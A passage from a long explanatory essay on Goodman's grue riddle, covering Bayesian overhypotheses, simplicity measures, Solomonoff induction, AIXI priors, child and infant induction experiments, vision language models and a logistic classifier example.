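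The model can learn in this way which features are uniform within a group because "bags are uniform in colour" and "bags are uniform in size" have different likelihoods given the bags already opened, whereas the green and grue hypotheses have the same likelihood until *t*. But the modellers gave it colour and size as features. Suppose they had instead described each marble by a feature with one value for marbles that are red and drawn before *t* or blue and drawn later, and another for the reverse. Every bag emptied before *t* is as uniform in this feature as in colour. The model would learn the same low α, and after one red marble drawn from a fresh bag just before *t*, it would predict that the next marble, drawn after *t*, will be blue. If the modellers had supplied both features, the marbles drawn before *t* would have supported both equally.

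## Does simplicity depend on the language?

A Bayesian needs a reason to give the grue hypothesis a low prior, and many people think the reason is that it is more complicated than the green hypothesis. "All emeralds are green" takes four words. Its rival, spelled out, is "emeralds examined before *t* are green, and all others are blue". Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have observed. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, describe this as the answer to Goodman from learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning. They object that it rests on the philosophical assumption that the simplest hypothesis is the one most likely to lead to the truth.

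Even if we grant that assumption, we still have to say which hypothesis is simplest. "Green" and "blue" can be used to define "grue" and "bleen", and vice versa. A grue-speaker can therefore say "all emeralds are grue" in four words, but has to say "emeralds examined before *t* are grue, and all others are bleen" to mean that they are all green. So a word count favours whichever hypothesis the speaker already has a word for. A better measure of simplicity might not have this fault, and mathematicians have proposed measures for curves and for computer programs.

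### A cubic that becomes a straight line

Graham Priest argued in "Gruesome Simplicity" (1976) that which curve through a set of points is simplest depends on how we express the quantities. Suppose a spring stretches by 0, 1 and 2 centimetres under weights of 0, 1 and 2 kilograms. If *x* is the weight and *y* the stretch, the straight line *y* = *x* fits all three points. So does the cubic *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added term is zero at all three weights. At 3 kilograms, the line predicts a stretch of 3 centimetres and the cubic predicts 9.

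Most people would choose the line because it is simpler. But suppose an engineer records a different quantity, *y*′ = *y* − *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2).

| Weight *x* | *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) | Line: *y* | Line: *y*′ | Cubic: *y* | Cubic: *y*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | −20 | 28 | 4 |

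Her three data points are the same as ours, but in her terms the cubic is the straight line *y*′ = *x*, and our line is the cubic *y*′ = *x* − *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). If she also chooses the simplest curve, she predicts a *y*′ of 3 at 3 kilograms, which is a stretch of 9 centimetres. Her prediction then differs from ours, although we have applied the same rule to the same observations.

Scientists often find good laws by recoding their data, so we can't reject *y*′ as artificial just because it mixes the weight into what should be a measurement of length. Economists do something similar when they adjust unemployment figures for the season, subtracting an amount that depends on the month and then looking for a simple trend in what remains. Astronomers plot the brightness of Leavitt's stars against the logarithm of their periods because the relation is then close to a straight line.

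Another reply is that the line belongs to a smaller family of curves. Straight lines have two adjustable numbers and cubics have four, so a cubic is much more likely than a line to pass through three points by luck. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why this does not settle the matter. Its example uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round like a clock with nineteen hours. A learner sees that an unknown function gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and has to guess its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three points, and they are split equally among the nineteen possible values at 0. The function *x* predicts 0, while *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) predicts 9.

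There are 361 straight lines in this arithmetic and 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. However, the second function also belongs to a family of 361, made by adding each straight line to *x*³ − 4*x*². A learner who starts with this family runs no greater risk of fitting the points by luck than one who starts with the straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that choosing the family looks like cheating, because they built it after seeing the data. But our engineer would have started with the corresponding family for her spring before measuring anything, since to her its members are the straight lines. Scorzato notes that the usual statistical penalties for extra parameters make sense only once we have chosen how to parametrize the hypotheses.

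He also describes the most extreme form of recoding, in which a symbol Ξ stands for a quantity that is zero exactly when all of a theory's assumptions hold. Any theory, however long, can then be written as "Ξ = 0". Lewis had warned of the same trick with his "everything is *F*".

### Titelbaum's theorem

Michael Titelbaum generalized the problem in "Not Enough There There" (2010). His theorem is not limited to simplicity. It concerns any relation of the form "this evidence favours one hypothesis over another", and it shows that no such relation can meet four conditions together:

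- It is formal, so it treats all predicates alike, and exchanging some predicates for others throughout does not change the verdict.
- It sometimes favours one hypothesis over another when the evidence is logically compatible with both.
- It never favours each of two hypotheses over the other.
- Its verdict depends on what the sentences state and not on the language that states them.

A small case shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose there are two emeralds, *a* and *b*, and each is green or blue.

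1. The evidence is that *b* is green, that someone examined *b* before *t*, and that nobody examined *a* before *t*. Suppose it favours "*a* is green" over "*a* is blue".
2. Replace "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen". A formal relation must give the same verdict, so the new evidence, that *b* is grue and the same facts about examination, favours "*a* is grue" over "*a* is bleen".
3. Since someone examined *b* before *t*, "*b* is grue" and "*b* is green" state the same fact. So the evidence has not changed.
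4. Since nobody examined *a* before *t*, "*a* is grue" means that *a* is blue, and "*a* is bleen" means that it is green.
5. So the evidence favours "*a* is blue" over "*a* is green", which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Titelbaum proved that this kind of reversal is possible quite generally, not just in the example of coloured stones. Any formal account of support that goes beyond deduction must therefore yield different results in different languages. He concluded that evidence alone cannot make one hypothesis better supported than another.

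Titelbaum's theorem is compatible with several positions. Lewis and Bradley reject its first condition because they hold that some predicates are natural and that support should not treat the others the same way. Norton also rejects it, since his theory relies on facts about gems. A subjective Bayesian can make support relative to a person's prior. But if support treats all predicates alike, the theorem shows that no definition of simplicity can produce the preference for green.

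### The shortest program

The most ambitious definition comes from computer science. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently had the idea of measuring the complexity of data by the length of the computer program needed to produce it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

*K*(*s*) = the length of the shortest program whose output is *s*

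A string of a million 0s is simple by this measure, because a short program can print it. So are the first million binary digits of π. A string recording the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

The definition seems to depend on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. Suppose *A* and *B* are general-purpose languages, meaning each can express any computation.

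1. Since *A* is general-purpose, someone can write an interpreter for *B* in it, which is a program that reads any *B* program and carries it out. Let its length be *c* bits.
2. Take the shortest *B* program for a string *s* and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is an *A* program that prints *s*.
3. So the complexity of *s* in *A* is at most its complexity in *B* plus *c*.
4. The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter for *A* written in *B*.

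For any string, the two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. If that interpreter is 10,000 bits long and the shortest program for some data is ten million bits long, changing the language changes the complexity by at most 0.1%.

Solomonoff used program length to define a prior for predicting sequences. In a simple version, each program that prints an endless sequence gets a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A technical restriction on which strings count as programs keeps the total weight at or below 1. The predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far, then predicts the continuation with the greatest total weight among the remaining programs.

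This method makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that some program prints. Each time it predicts wrongly, programs with at least half of the remaining weight failed to predict correctly, and it discards them. After *n* mistakes, at most 2⁻ⁿ of the weight is left. But the shortest correct program is never discarded, and its weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the complexity of the sequence. So *n* cannot exceed *K*. Changing the language changes *K*, and therefore the limit on the number of mistakes, by at most a constant. Given unlimited data, the method will eventually stop making mistakes on such a sequence whichever fixed general-purpose language it uses.

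### Why the theorem does not help before *t*

Goodman asked about the first emerald examined after *t*, and a limit on the total number of mistakes does not tell us what to expect of that one. Suppose we record the colours of emeralds in the order we examine them, writing 0 for green and 1 for blue, and that *t* falls after the hundredth. The record is all 0s if all emeralds are green, and a hundred 0s followed by 1s if all are grue.

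Let *A* be an ordinary programming language. Let *B* be the same as *A*, except that it flips every digit of the output after the hundredth, turning 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s. *B* is also a general-purpose language, since a program can include an instruction that flips those digits back. The lengths below are invented for illustration.

| Record | Shortest program in *A* | Shortest program in *B* |
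|---|---|---|
| 0s throughout (all emeralds green) | 20 bits | 50 bits |
| A hundred 0s, then 1s (all emeralds grue) | 50 bits | 20 bits |

The second column contains the same lengths as the first, but swapped, because the *A* program that prints only 0s prints the grue record when we run it in *B*. Under Solomonoff's prior, someone who uses *A* considers the green record 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as probable as the grue one, while someone who uses *B* reverses that ratio. Observing a hundred green emeralds doesn't change either person's ratio, because the observations are consistent with both programs.

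The invariance theorem permits this reversal, since the reversal changes each length by only 30 bits and most interpreters are longer than that. If the emeralds examined after *t* are green, the person who uses *B* will make at most 50 wrong predictions and then expect green like everyone else. But another language reverses the digits after the millionth emerald. Writing down the number one million takes only about 20 bits, so delaying *t* makes the grue record only slightly more complex in *A*, however many green emeralds people examine in the meantime.

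Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Solomonoff's method does not guarantee fewer than *m* mistakes on a sequence whose shortest program is longer than *m* bits. For any *m*, some general-purpose languages have no programs of *m* bits or fewer.

### The search for a natural computer

*B* is an odd language, and that may seem reason enough to exclude it. Müller tried to give this reaction a mathematical basis in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), beginning with an even odder case. Let *s* be the string of results from a million coin tosses. On a natural computer, a random program prints *s* with probability of about 2 to the power of minus a million. Another computer could be designed to print *s* if its input is the single digit 0, and otherwise to remove an initial 1 and run the rest of the input as the natural computer would. This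 machine can carry out any computation, but a random program prints *s* on it with probability greater than one half.

Müller noticed that the bad computer can imitate the natural one after reading one extra digit, whereas the natural computer needs about a million digits to imitate the bad one, because it must read *s*. He therefore imagined a random walk among all universal computers, which are those that can imitate every other. At each step, the current computer reads a random digit, and the walk moves to the computer it then imitates. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, these shares would measure how natural the computers are. Averaging complexity over all computers, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

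Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches certainty. A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever, so it never settles into a stable pattern. He also found restricted sets of computers for which the shares do exist. But we can relabel the outputs of all the computers in such a set in the same way and get another set that works equally well, so the choice of set is also arbitrary.

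This relabelling amounts to renaming the objects that the strings describe. Flipping every digit after the hundredth is one such relabelling, with 0 standing for green in one scheme and for grue in the other. Müller argued that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will fail because of the same ambiguity. His proof covers only his own construction, but the argument is convincing for any method that relies only on the computers' ability to imitate one another. It does not rule out methods that appeal to what the strings describe.

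In *Law without law* (2019), Müller connects the lack of a correct machine with Goodman's riddle. He proposes a theory in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer will experience next, and he accepts only predictions that are the same for every universal machine. The observer may choose any machine but must then keep to it. Under this rule, the theory makes some definite long-run predictions. For a single next observation, though, a suitable choice of machine can produce almost any probability, so the theory makes no prediction about the first emerald examined after *t*.

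### When the mistakes never come to light

A bad choice of language can do more lasting damage to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which gives every computable environment a prior based on program length and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, such as never opening a certain door, they constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from this behaviour and then never rewards it again.

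AIXI follows the prescribed behaviour as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so. It therefore never sees what would happen if it disobeyed, and its observations don't change the weight of the threatening hypothesis. The moment of disobedience corresponds to Goodman's *t*, and the agent's own behaviour prevents it from arriving. Leike and Hutter concluded that there is no invariance theorem for AIXI, because the bias of a bad prior can last indefinitely. They noted that extra exploration can reduce the problem.

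Someone who only predicts does not face this danger, because her expectations don't affect which emeralds she observes. But Neth raised a different difficulty for her in "A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction" (2023). No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce more output, and no general procedure can determine this. Defenders of the method reply that we can use computable approximations. They answer the complaint that the method depends on the choice of language by saying that predictors based on different languages eventually agree. Neth argued that they cannot rely on both answers, because computable approximations do not always come to agree.

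An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows why computable methods are weaker. Given any computable predictor, we can write a program that calculates which outcome the predictor assigns the higher probability at each step and then prints the opposite. The predictor will be wrong every time, even though a program generates the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this result and treat Solomonoff's method as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing power rather than a practical procedure.

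### Aaronson on the size of the problem

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that the choice of vocabulary matters less than Goodman's emerald example suggests. In "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011), he distinguishes the length of a single hypothesis from the rate at which hypotheses get longer as the problem grows. A language with "grue" and "bleen" in place of "green" and "blue" might make every description ten times as long, but it would hardly ever turn slow growth into very fast growth.

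For example, suppose we classify objects by *n* yes-or-no features, and a systematic rule takes about *n*² symbols to state. With 30 features, that is 900 symbols, or 9,000 in the awkward language. A table that lists every combination of features has 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion. The rule is shorter than the table in either language, and the gap grows with *n*. Aaronson allowed an exception for languages that differ in expressive power, such as one that cannot state differential equations.

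This explains why scientists who compare rich theories seldom worry about grue. A theory of planetary motion that needs a new correction for every observation will look worse than Newton's in any vocabulary that can express both. However, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both short, so a factor of ten is enough to change which one is simpler. Aaronson granted that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of an emerald, and he did not claim to have solved the riddle. He thought that why "green" suits the world better than "grue" is a question more about the world than about our concepts, and that analysing language would not answer it.

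### Scorzato on what we can measure

Scorzato tries to tie simplicity to the world by restricting recoding to quantities that someone can measure. On his account, a scientific model must list the quantities assumed to be directly measurable and the precision of their measurements. Two formulations of a model are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. He then defines a model's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. The definition of Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, does not mention measurement, so we are free to choose a language in which a model's complexity is trivial.

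The requirement of equal precision excludes "Ξ = 0". For most theories, nobody can read Ξ off an instrument as a single value with one unbroken margin of error. "Grue" fails the requirement in the same way, because its margin of error splits in two near *t*.

Scorzato illustrates the point with the Bielefeld conspiracy, a German joke that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. A believer has to say that people rarely lie, except for those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always lie. The believer could shorten the theory by inventing the term "Ξ-people" for everyone outside that group and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie, which is as short as the ordinary assumption. But to gain anything from this, the believer would have to replace "people" with "Ξ-people" in the rest of history and science. Surveys do not record whether each respondent claims to have lived in Bielefeld, as this would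 require.

The best reply to someone who invents a word to shorten one hypothesis is that the word usually lengthens many others. A mineralogist who holds that emeralds are grue, but that grass and copper salts stay green after *t*, needs both "grue" and "green". Her theory as a whole is therefore longer than ours, in which all three stay green.

The reply works less well for the spring. At exactly 3 kilograms, a stretch of 9 ± 0.1 centimetres becomes a *y*′ of 3 ± 0.1, still one unbroken range. If the weight is slightly uncertain, the region of possible values bends a little but does not split. So the demand for unbroken margins excludes recodings that jump, such as "grue", much more firmly than smooth ones. If *y*′ is acceptable, the line and the cubic each have a short formulation, and neither is simpler by Scorzato's measure. He could answer that rulers show *y* and that we have to calculate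 *y*′. That is true of our rulers and may be enough for his purpose, which is to describe how scientists choose theories, but it makes the verdict depend on which instruments we have.

### Universal induction from where we stand

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They point out that we can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity, because some code always gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior makes most probable. They also deny that experience could have supplied the right preference. Suppose a population of creatures contains every function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers in equal proportion, and a creature survives each day only if it answers that day's question correctly. After three days, all the survivors have answered 4, 8 and 11 correctly, but only one in nineteen of them survives the fourth day, the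 same as by chance.

They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a pointer someone needs to reach a piece of information from her present position. The words "text of *Hamlet*" are enough for a person who owns a copy, but someone without one might need the whole play. A learner's "information vantage point", in their terms, is everything she can already consult, such as books, data and software. They then apply Solomonoff's method to programs that can look things up there. They think this settles which language to use, because a learner who knows of a better language can look that up too.

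They score each predictor by its loss, the number of bits of surprise at what happens. A predictor that gives every outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one bit each time. They prove that a rival's loss can be lower than their method's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant that depends on the underlying machine. A rival can therefore beat the method by a wide margin only if someone has built part of the answer into it, and no short program can create such information from nothing.

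The gemmologist can't be sure that the next emerald will be green, but if this argument is right, no predictor available to her is much better overall than one that uses everything she has. The argument also explains why the cubic in the clock arithmetic looks contrived. Ebtekar and colleagues note that they could have specified the straight line after seeing a single point, but could not have picked out that cubic until they had seen all three.

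Still, the guarantee holds whichever language a learner starts with. Suppose a grue-speaker's books and software all use "grue" and "bleen", so that the grue record has the shorter program in his language. He expects the first emerald after *t* to be blue. If it and the later ones are green, the gemmologist's predictor does better than his, but this is consistent with the theorem because her green hypothesis counts as information that his library lacked. If they are blue, her errors are consistent with the theorem for the same reason. The theorem compares each learner with the rivals available to that learner and does not rank one language above another.

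Ebtekar and colleagues could reply that no such library exists and that we have to reason from our actual situation. This reply brings their view close to Goodman's. "Grue" has been easy to look up since he published it, but people have written far more using "green", which is accessible for much the same reason that it is entrenched. The charge of luck that Goodman faced therefore applies to accessibility as well.

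## What people and infants project, and how they learn to

Theories based on entrenchment, similarity and background knowledge each imply an explanation of why people expect what they do, which psychologists can test. If people rely on the past use of words, infants who cannot yet speak should have no basis for favouring one regularity over another, and a change in how adults name things should change what children project. If people rely on an inborn sense of visible similarity, they should generalize to the things that look most like the examined case, regardless of what those things are called. If they rely on learned background knowledge, they should generalize more boldly about some kinds of thing than others, even when all the kinds are new to them.

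### One sample of floridium and twenty obese men

In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about a blue bird called a shreeble, an obese man from a tribe called the Barratos, and a sample of a rare element called floridium that conducted electricity. They then estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or floridium samples would have the same property, and explained each estimate. Some students read about one case of each kind, and others read about three or twenty cases that all had the property. The averages below combine the three sample sizes.

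| Property | Average estimate | Students who said the kind is uniform in this respect | Students who said it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 94% | 31 | 6 |
| Barratos men are brown | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 84% | 8 | 19 |
| Shreebles are blue | 81% | 6 | 22 |
| Barratos men are obese | 58% | 5 | 31 |

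After a single sample of floridium, students' most common estimate was 100%. They generalized less from twenty obese men than from that one sample. The number of cases clearly affected their estimates for obesity, but its effect on their estimates for blue shreebles was small enough to be due to chance.

This is Goodman's contrast between copper and third sons, and it is a problem for the simplest version of his theory. Nobody had projected "shreeble", "Barratos" or "floridium", while "blue", "obese" and "conducts electricity" all have long records of projection, so entrenchment gives little reason to treat these generalizations differently. Overhypotheses explain the difference better. The students believed that samples of an element behave alike and that people in a tribe differ in weight. Each belief is about a particular kind of property in a particular kind of thing, which is why the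 students' estimates from the same men were 94% for colour and 58% for weight.

The students might have thought of their reasons only after giving their estimates. A second experiment by Nisbett and colleagues gives better evidence that such beliefs guide generalization. Students at the University of Michigan watched videos of young men who supposedly attended either Michigan or Ohio State University. Each man made a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and the students estimated how many of 100 others had chosen the same. Beforehand, half the students had listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question, a task designed to make students there seem more alike. They generalized more from the same videos than the other half did.

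### Sharks, dolphins and tropical fish

Adults have had years to learn which kinds are uniform in which respects. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested four-year-olds, who know very little biology. In one trial, an experimenter showed a child a tropical fish and said that it stays underwater to breathe, then showed a dolphin and said that it pops above the water to breathe. The child then saw a shark that looked much more like the dolphin, but the experimenter called it a "fish" and asked whether it breathed like the fish or like the dolphin.

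Over twenty such sets of pictures, the children chose the answer that matched the name 68% of the time. Of them, 37% consistently went by kind, and none consistently went by appearance. Other children, who had not heard the facts about the first two animals, got 53% right, about what guessing would produce. When the name and the appearance pointed to the same answer, another group chose it 88% of the time. Adults went by kind 86% of the time in a similar test with harder facts, such as the structure of a bird's heart.

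Visible similarity therefore does not control even a four-year-old's inductions. Quine could accept this, since he thought that people improve on their inborn standard, but it is surprising that they do so before learning any science. Goodman could point out that the children relied on words with a long record in their community. On his theory, a synonym should work as well as the original word. In a further experiment, the experimenter called one rabbit a "rabbit" and another a "bunny", or used a broader term for one of the pair, such as "flower" for a rose. Children still went by kind 63% of the time, but only one of sixteen did so consistently, compared with five of sixteen when the names were identical. Hearing the same word twice therefore probably helped.

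The children also distinguished between properties, though imperfectly. When Gelman and Markman asked about properties such as weight, which depend more on an animal's size than on its species, the share of choices based on kind fell to 49%. Four of the twenty children consistently chose by appearance, while four consistently chose by kind, even though being fish doesn't make a shark and a tropical fish weigh the same.

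Some evidence conflicts with the view that young children rely on kinds. *When Looks Are Everything* describes experiments in which four- and five-year-olds learned to sort artificial, animal-like creatures into categories that conflicted with the creatures' appearance, but ignored those categories when predicting further properties. One possible explanation is that a child who has often heard people talk about fish has reason to think that fish have much in common, but has no such reason for a category that an experimenter has just invented. If so, children use a category for induction only once they have learned to trust it, which is compatible with both Goodman's account and explanations based on background knowledge. The result is still evidence against the idea that children treat every named category as a natural kind from the start, a possibility that Gelman and Markman had left open.

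### What nine-month-olds expect from a box

Infants provide a better test of whether projection requires words. Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, adapted Goodman's bags of marbles for nine-month-olds. An experimenter closed her eyes and took four objects from a box, all the same shape but different colours. She did the same with two more boxes, each holding a different shape. From a fourth box she took an object of a new shape, such as a star, and then either a second star or an object of another shape. If the infants had formed the overhypothesis that each box is uniform in shape, only the mismatched object should surprise them. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign of surprise.

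An infant might simply find two different shapes more interesting than two stars. To rule this out, the experimenter showed another group the same final display, but took the odd object from the first box, which held objects of the same shape. Dewar and Xu also repeated the experiment with boxes that were uniform in colour instead of shape. In the last version, the experimenter took nothing from the first three boxes. The table gives the average looking times in seconds.

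| What the infants saw | Second object matched | Second object did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes uniform in shape | 11.3 | 14.3 |
| The same, but the odd object came from the first box | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| Boxes uniform in colour | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| The same, but the odd object came from the first box | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Nothing taken from the first three boxes (shape) | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Nothing taken from the first three boxes (colour) | 7.6 | 7.8 |

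Infants looked reliably longer at the mismatch only when it violated the pattern of the earlier boxes. The evidence is stronger for shape than for colour, because the difference in results between the colour experiment and the version without earlier samples could be due to chance.

These infants could not have relied on a record of using the words "box", "star" or "uniform in shape". A dozen objects were enough to produce the expectation, which did not appear without them. So projecting one regularity rather than another does not require a history of verbal projection. Goodman could reply that his theory concerns which hypotheses people with a language should project, and that he never denied that creatures without one form habits. That reply is fair, but it means that verbal entrenchment develops in people who already generalize selectively.

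The infants' evidence also fitted a grue-like rival hypothesis, that the first three boxes are uniform and every later box is mixed. Infants who followed this rival would have found a second star more surprising than a sphere, but their looking times show the opposite. We cannot tell from the experiment whether they were born with this preference or acquired it in nine months of experience. The experiment shows that infants, like the hierarchical model, can learn which feature is uniform, but not how they came to perceive shape and colour as features.

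### Teaching toddlers to go by shape

Words still affect what children project when they are older. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) showed this in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* by changing the words that children heard. Three-year-olds systematically extend an object's name to other objects of the same shape, but seventeen-month-olds do not yet do so. Eight seventeen-month-olds came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with objects that had invented names, such as "zup" and "dax". Each name applied to two objects that matched in shape but differed in colour, texture and size.

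In the eighth week, an experimenter showed each child a zup and asked for another one, offering three new objects that matched it only in shape, only in colour or only in texture. The trained children chose the match in shape 88% of the time, while eight untrained children did so 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A week later, the experimenter used names and objects that none of the children had met before. The trained children chose by shape 70% of the time and the untrained ones 34%. So besides learning what "zup" means, the trained children had come to expect *any* new name for an object to apply to things of one shape. Parents reported that the trained children had learned an average of 41 new names for objects over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children.

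A second experiment tested whether the names were necessary. One group repeated the training, and another played with the same objects without hearing any names. A third group learned two names for things that matched in colour and two for things that matched in texture. When tested with new names and objects, the first group chose by shape 65% of the time, and the other two 32% and 34% of the time. The children who had heard no names had noticed that the training objects went together by shape. When an experimenter named one of these objects, they extended the name by shape 62% of the time, but they did not carry this over to new objects.

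Each group had only eight children, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the experiment supports part of Goodman's view because changing the children's experience of naming changed what they projected. It does not show that naming practice can entrench every predicate. The third group learned to extend names by colour or texture, so children this young are flexible, but they could already see both features, and none of the names switched from one feature to another at a certain date. Smith and colleagues leave open whether such training needs a similarity space in which shape is already a separate dimension or can help to create one.

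The toddlers projected a name and did not have to predict any hidden property of a zup. Their task was therefore closer to working out which things "green" applies to than to predicting the colour of the next emerald. Still, Gelman and Markman's results suggest that the two tasks are connected, because once children accept that a shark is a "fish", they use the name to predict how it breathes.

### "Bears", "all bears" and "some bears"

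Adults also teach children generalizations directly, by telling them that bears hibernate or that dogs are friendly. Linguists call such sentences generic. They don't specify how many bears or dogs they cover, and they allow exceptions, so meeting one unfriendly dog does little to change the belief that dogs are friendly. Gelman, Star and Flukes (2002), in *Children's Use of Generics in Inductive Inferences*, found that preschool children and adults both distinguish generics from statements with "all" and "some". People were most willing to attribute a new property to a particular bear after hearing that all bears have it, less willing after hearing that bears have it, and least willing after hearing that some bears have it.

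Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated this experiment with vision language models, AI systems that accept pictures as well as text. Children in the original study had first shown that they recognized the animals and understood "all" and "some", so Padmanabhan and colleagues gave ten models similar tests. For example, when 12 blocks on a table were red and 8 were blue, a model had to answer that not all of them were red. Only two models, the versions of Qwen3-VL with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, did well enough to continue.

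These two models then received statements about 100 kinds of thing and ten invented properties, such as being "daxable" or having "the T9 hormone". Each statement came with a question about one member of the kind, either shown in a picture or described as "my bear". Both models gave "yes" the highest probability after "all", followed by the generic and then "some", the same order as in people. After generics, the probability was lower for inanimate things than for animals. In the larger model's middle layers, the internal representation of "every bear is daxable" was close to that of "all bears are daxable", which suggests that the model was responding to more than the wording. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that they did not show that these representations cause the answers, and that the models had learned from vastly more data than any child.

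The result shows that a system can learn this ordering from a record of human language and pictures, without a child's body or upbringing. But it is only indirectly relevant to Goodman's riddle, because the experiment did not test whether the models would project from a few examined bears to the rest. If all bears have the hormone, it follows logically that this one does, and even the generic statement that bears have it gives the model a generalization to apply. The experiment therefore concerns how language transmits a projection that somebody has already made, which may be one way a community's past projections influence its new members.

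### Projecting and being right to project

None of these experiments shows which predicates people *ought* to project. Goodman wanted to describe the inferences people accept on reflection, and the experiments do not settle what those are either, because people's reflective judgments can differ from their first answers.

In another experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, students read about David, who was choosing between two colleges. His friends liked the first and had many complaints about the second, but he spent a day at each and preferred the second. Of these students, 74% advised him to go by his own visits. Among students who also read that David chose what to see on each visit by dropping a pencil on a list of possibilities, only 56% gave that advice. Yet randomly planned visits are better evidence, because they are less likely to give a biased picture. When other students considered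 both versions, most of those with a preference recognized this. A theorist who relied on first answers would therefore conclude that random sampling makes evidence worse, while one who relied on reflection would conclude the opposite.

Even reflection does not provide a reason to expect green emeralds, since everyone in these experiments answered before *t*. Dewar and Xu's infants expected the fourth box to be uniform but were wrong on half of the trials, because the experimenter had decided in advance to alternate the two outcomes. We can infer from their looking times what they expected, but not whether three uniform boxes had given them a good reason to expect it.

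## What machine learners project when the training data fit several rules

Psychologists can only infer what an infant expected to come out of a box by timing how long she looks at it. An engineer who builds a machine learner can read every number behind its predictions, change one, and run the training again. In a small enough case, this reveals exactly what makes the learner project "green" or "grue".

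### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose a gemmologist has put a sticker on every green stone she has examined before *t*, and on none of the blue ones. Her stickers fit both the rule "green stones get stickers" and the rule "grue stones get stickers". An engineer wants a program that predicts the stickers from two numbers. The colour bit *c* is 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one. The period bit *s* is 0 for a stone examined before *t* and 1 for any other, so it is 0 for every stone in the training data.

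The program is a logistic classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total *z* into a probability:

*z* = *w*₁ × *c* + *w*₂ × *s* + *b*

chance of a sticker = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training starts with *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* at 0 and goes through the stones many times. The error on a stone is its label (1 if it has a sticker, 0 if not) minus the predicted chance of a sticker. After each stone, training changes each weight by a small amount proportional to the error times that weight's input.

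1. At first the program gives every stone a 50% chance of a sticker.
2. Each green stone has a sticker and *c* = 1, so it raises *w*₁. Blue stones have *c* = 0 and leave *w*₁ alone.
3. The constant *b* rises after green stones and falls after blue ones. As *w*₁ grows, the errors on green stones shrink, so *b* falls on balance.
4. Since *s* is always 0, no stone ever changes *w*₂.
5. Eventually *w*₁ is about 8, *w*₂ is still 0 and *b* is about −4. A green stone then has a total of 4, which gives a 98% chance of a sticker. A blue stone has a total of −4, which gives 2%.

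Because *w*₂ is 0, the program gives the same answers for stones examined after *t*. It has projected "green".

Suppose the engineer replaces *c* with *g* = *c* XOR *s*, which is 1 when exactly one of *c* and *s* is 1. A stone has *g* = 1 if and only if it is grue. Before *t*, *g* equals *c*, so the program receives the same numbers as it did with *c* and ends with the same weights.

| Stone | *c*, *s* | Chance of a sticker | *g*, *s* | Chance of a sticker |
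|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before *t* | 1, 0 | 98% | 1, 0 | 98% |
| Blue, examined before *t* | 0, 0 | 2% | 0, 0 | 2% |
| Green, not examined before *t* | 1, 1 | 98% | 0, 1 | 2% |
| Blue, not examined before *t* | 0, 1 | 2% | 1, 1 | 98% |

With the second encoding, the program projects "grue". The two encodings are as symmetrical as Goodman's definitions, since *c* is also *g* XOR *s*.

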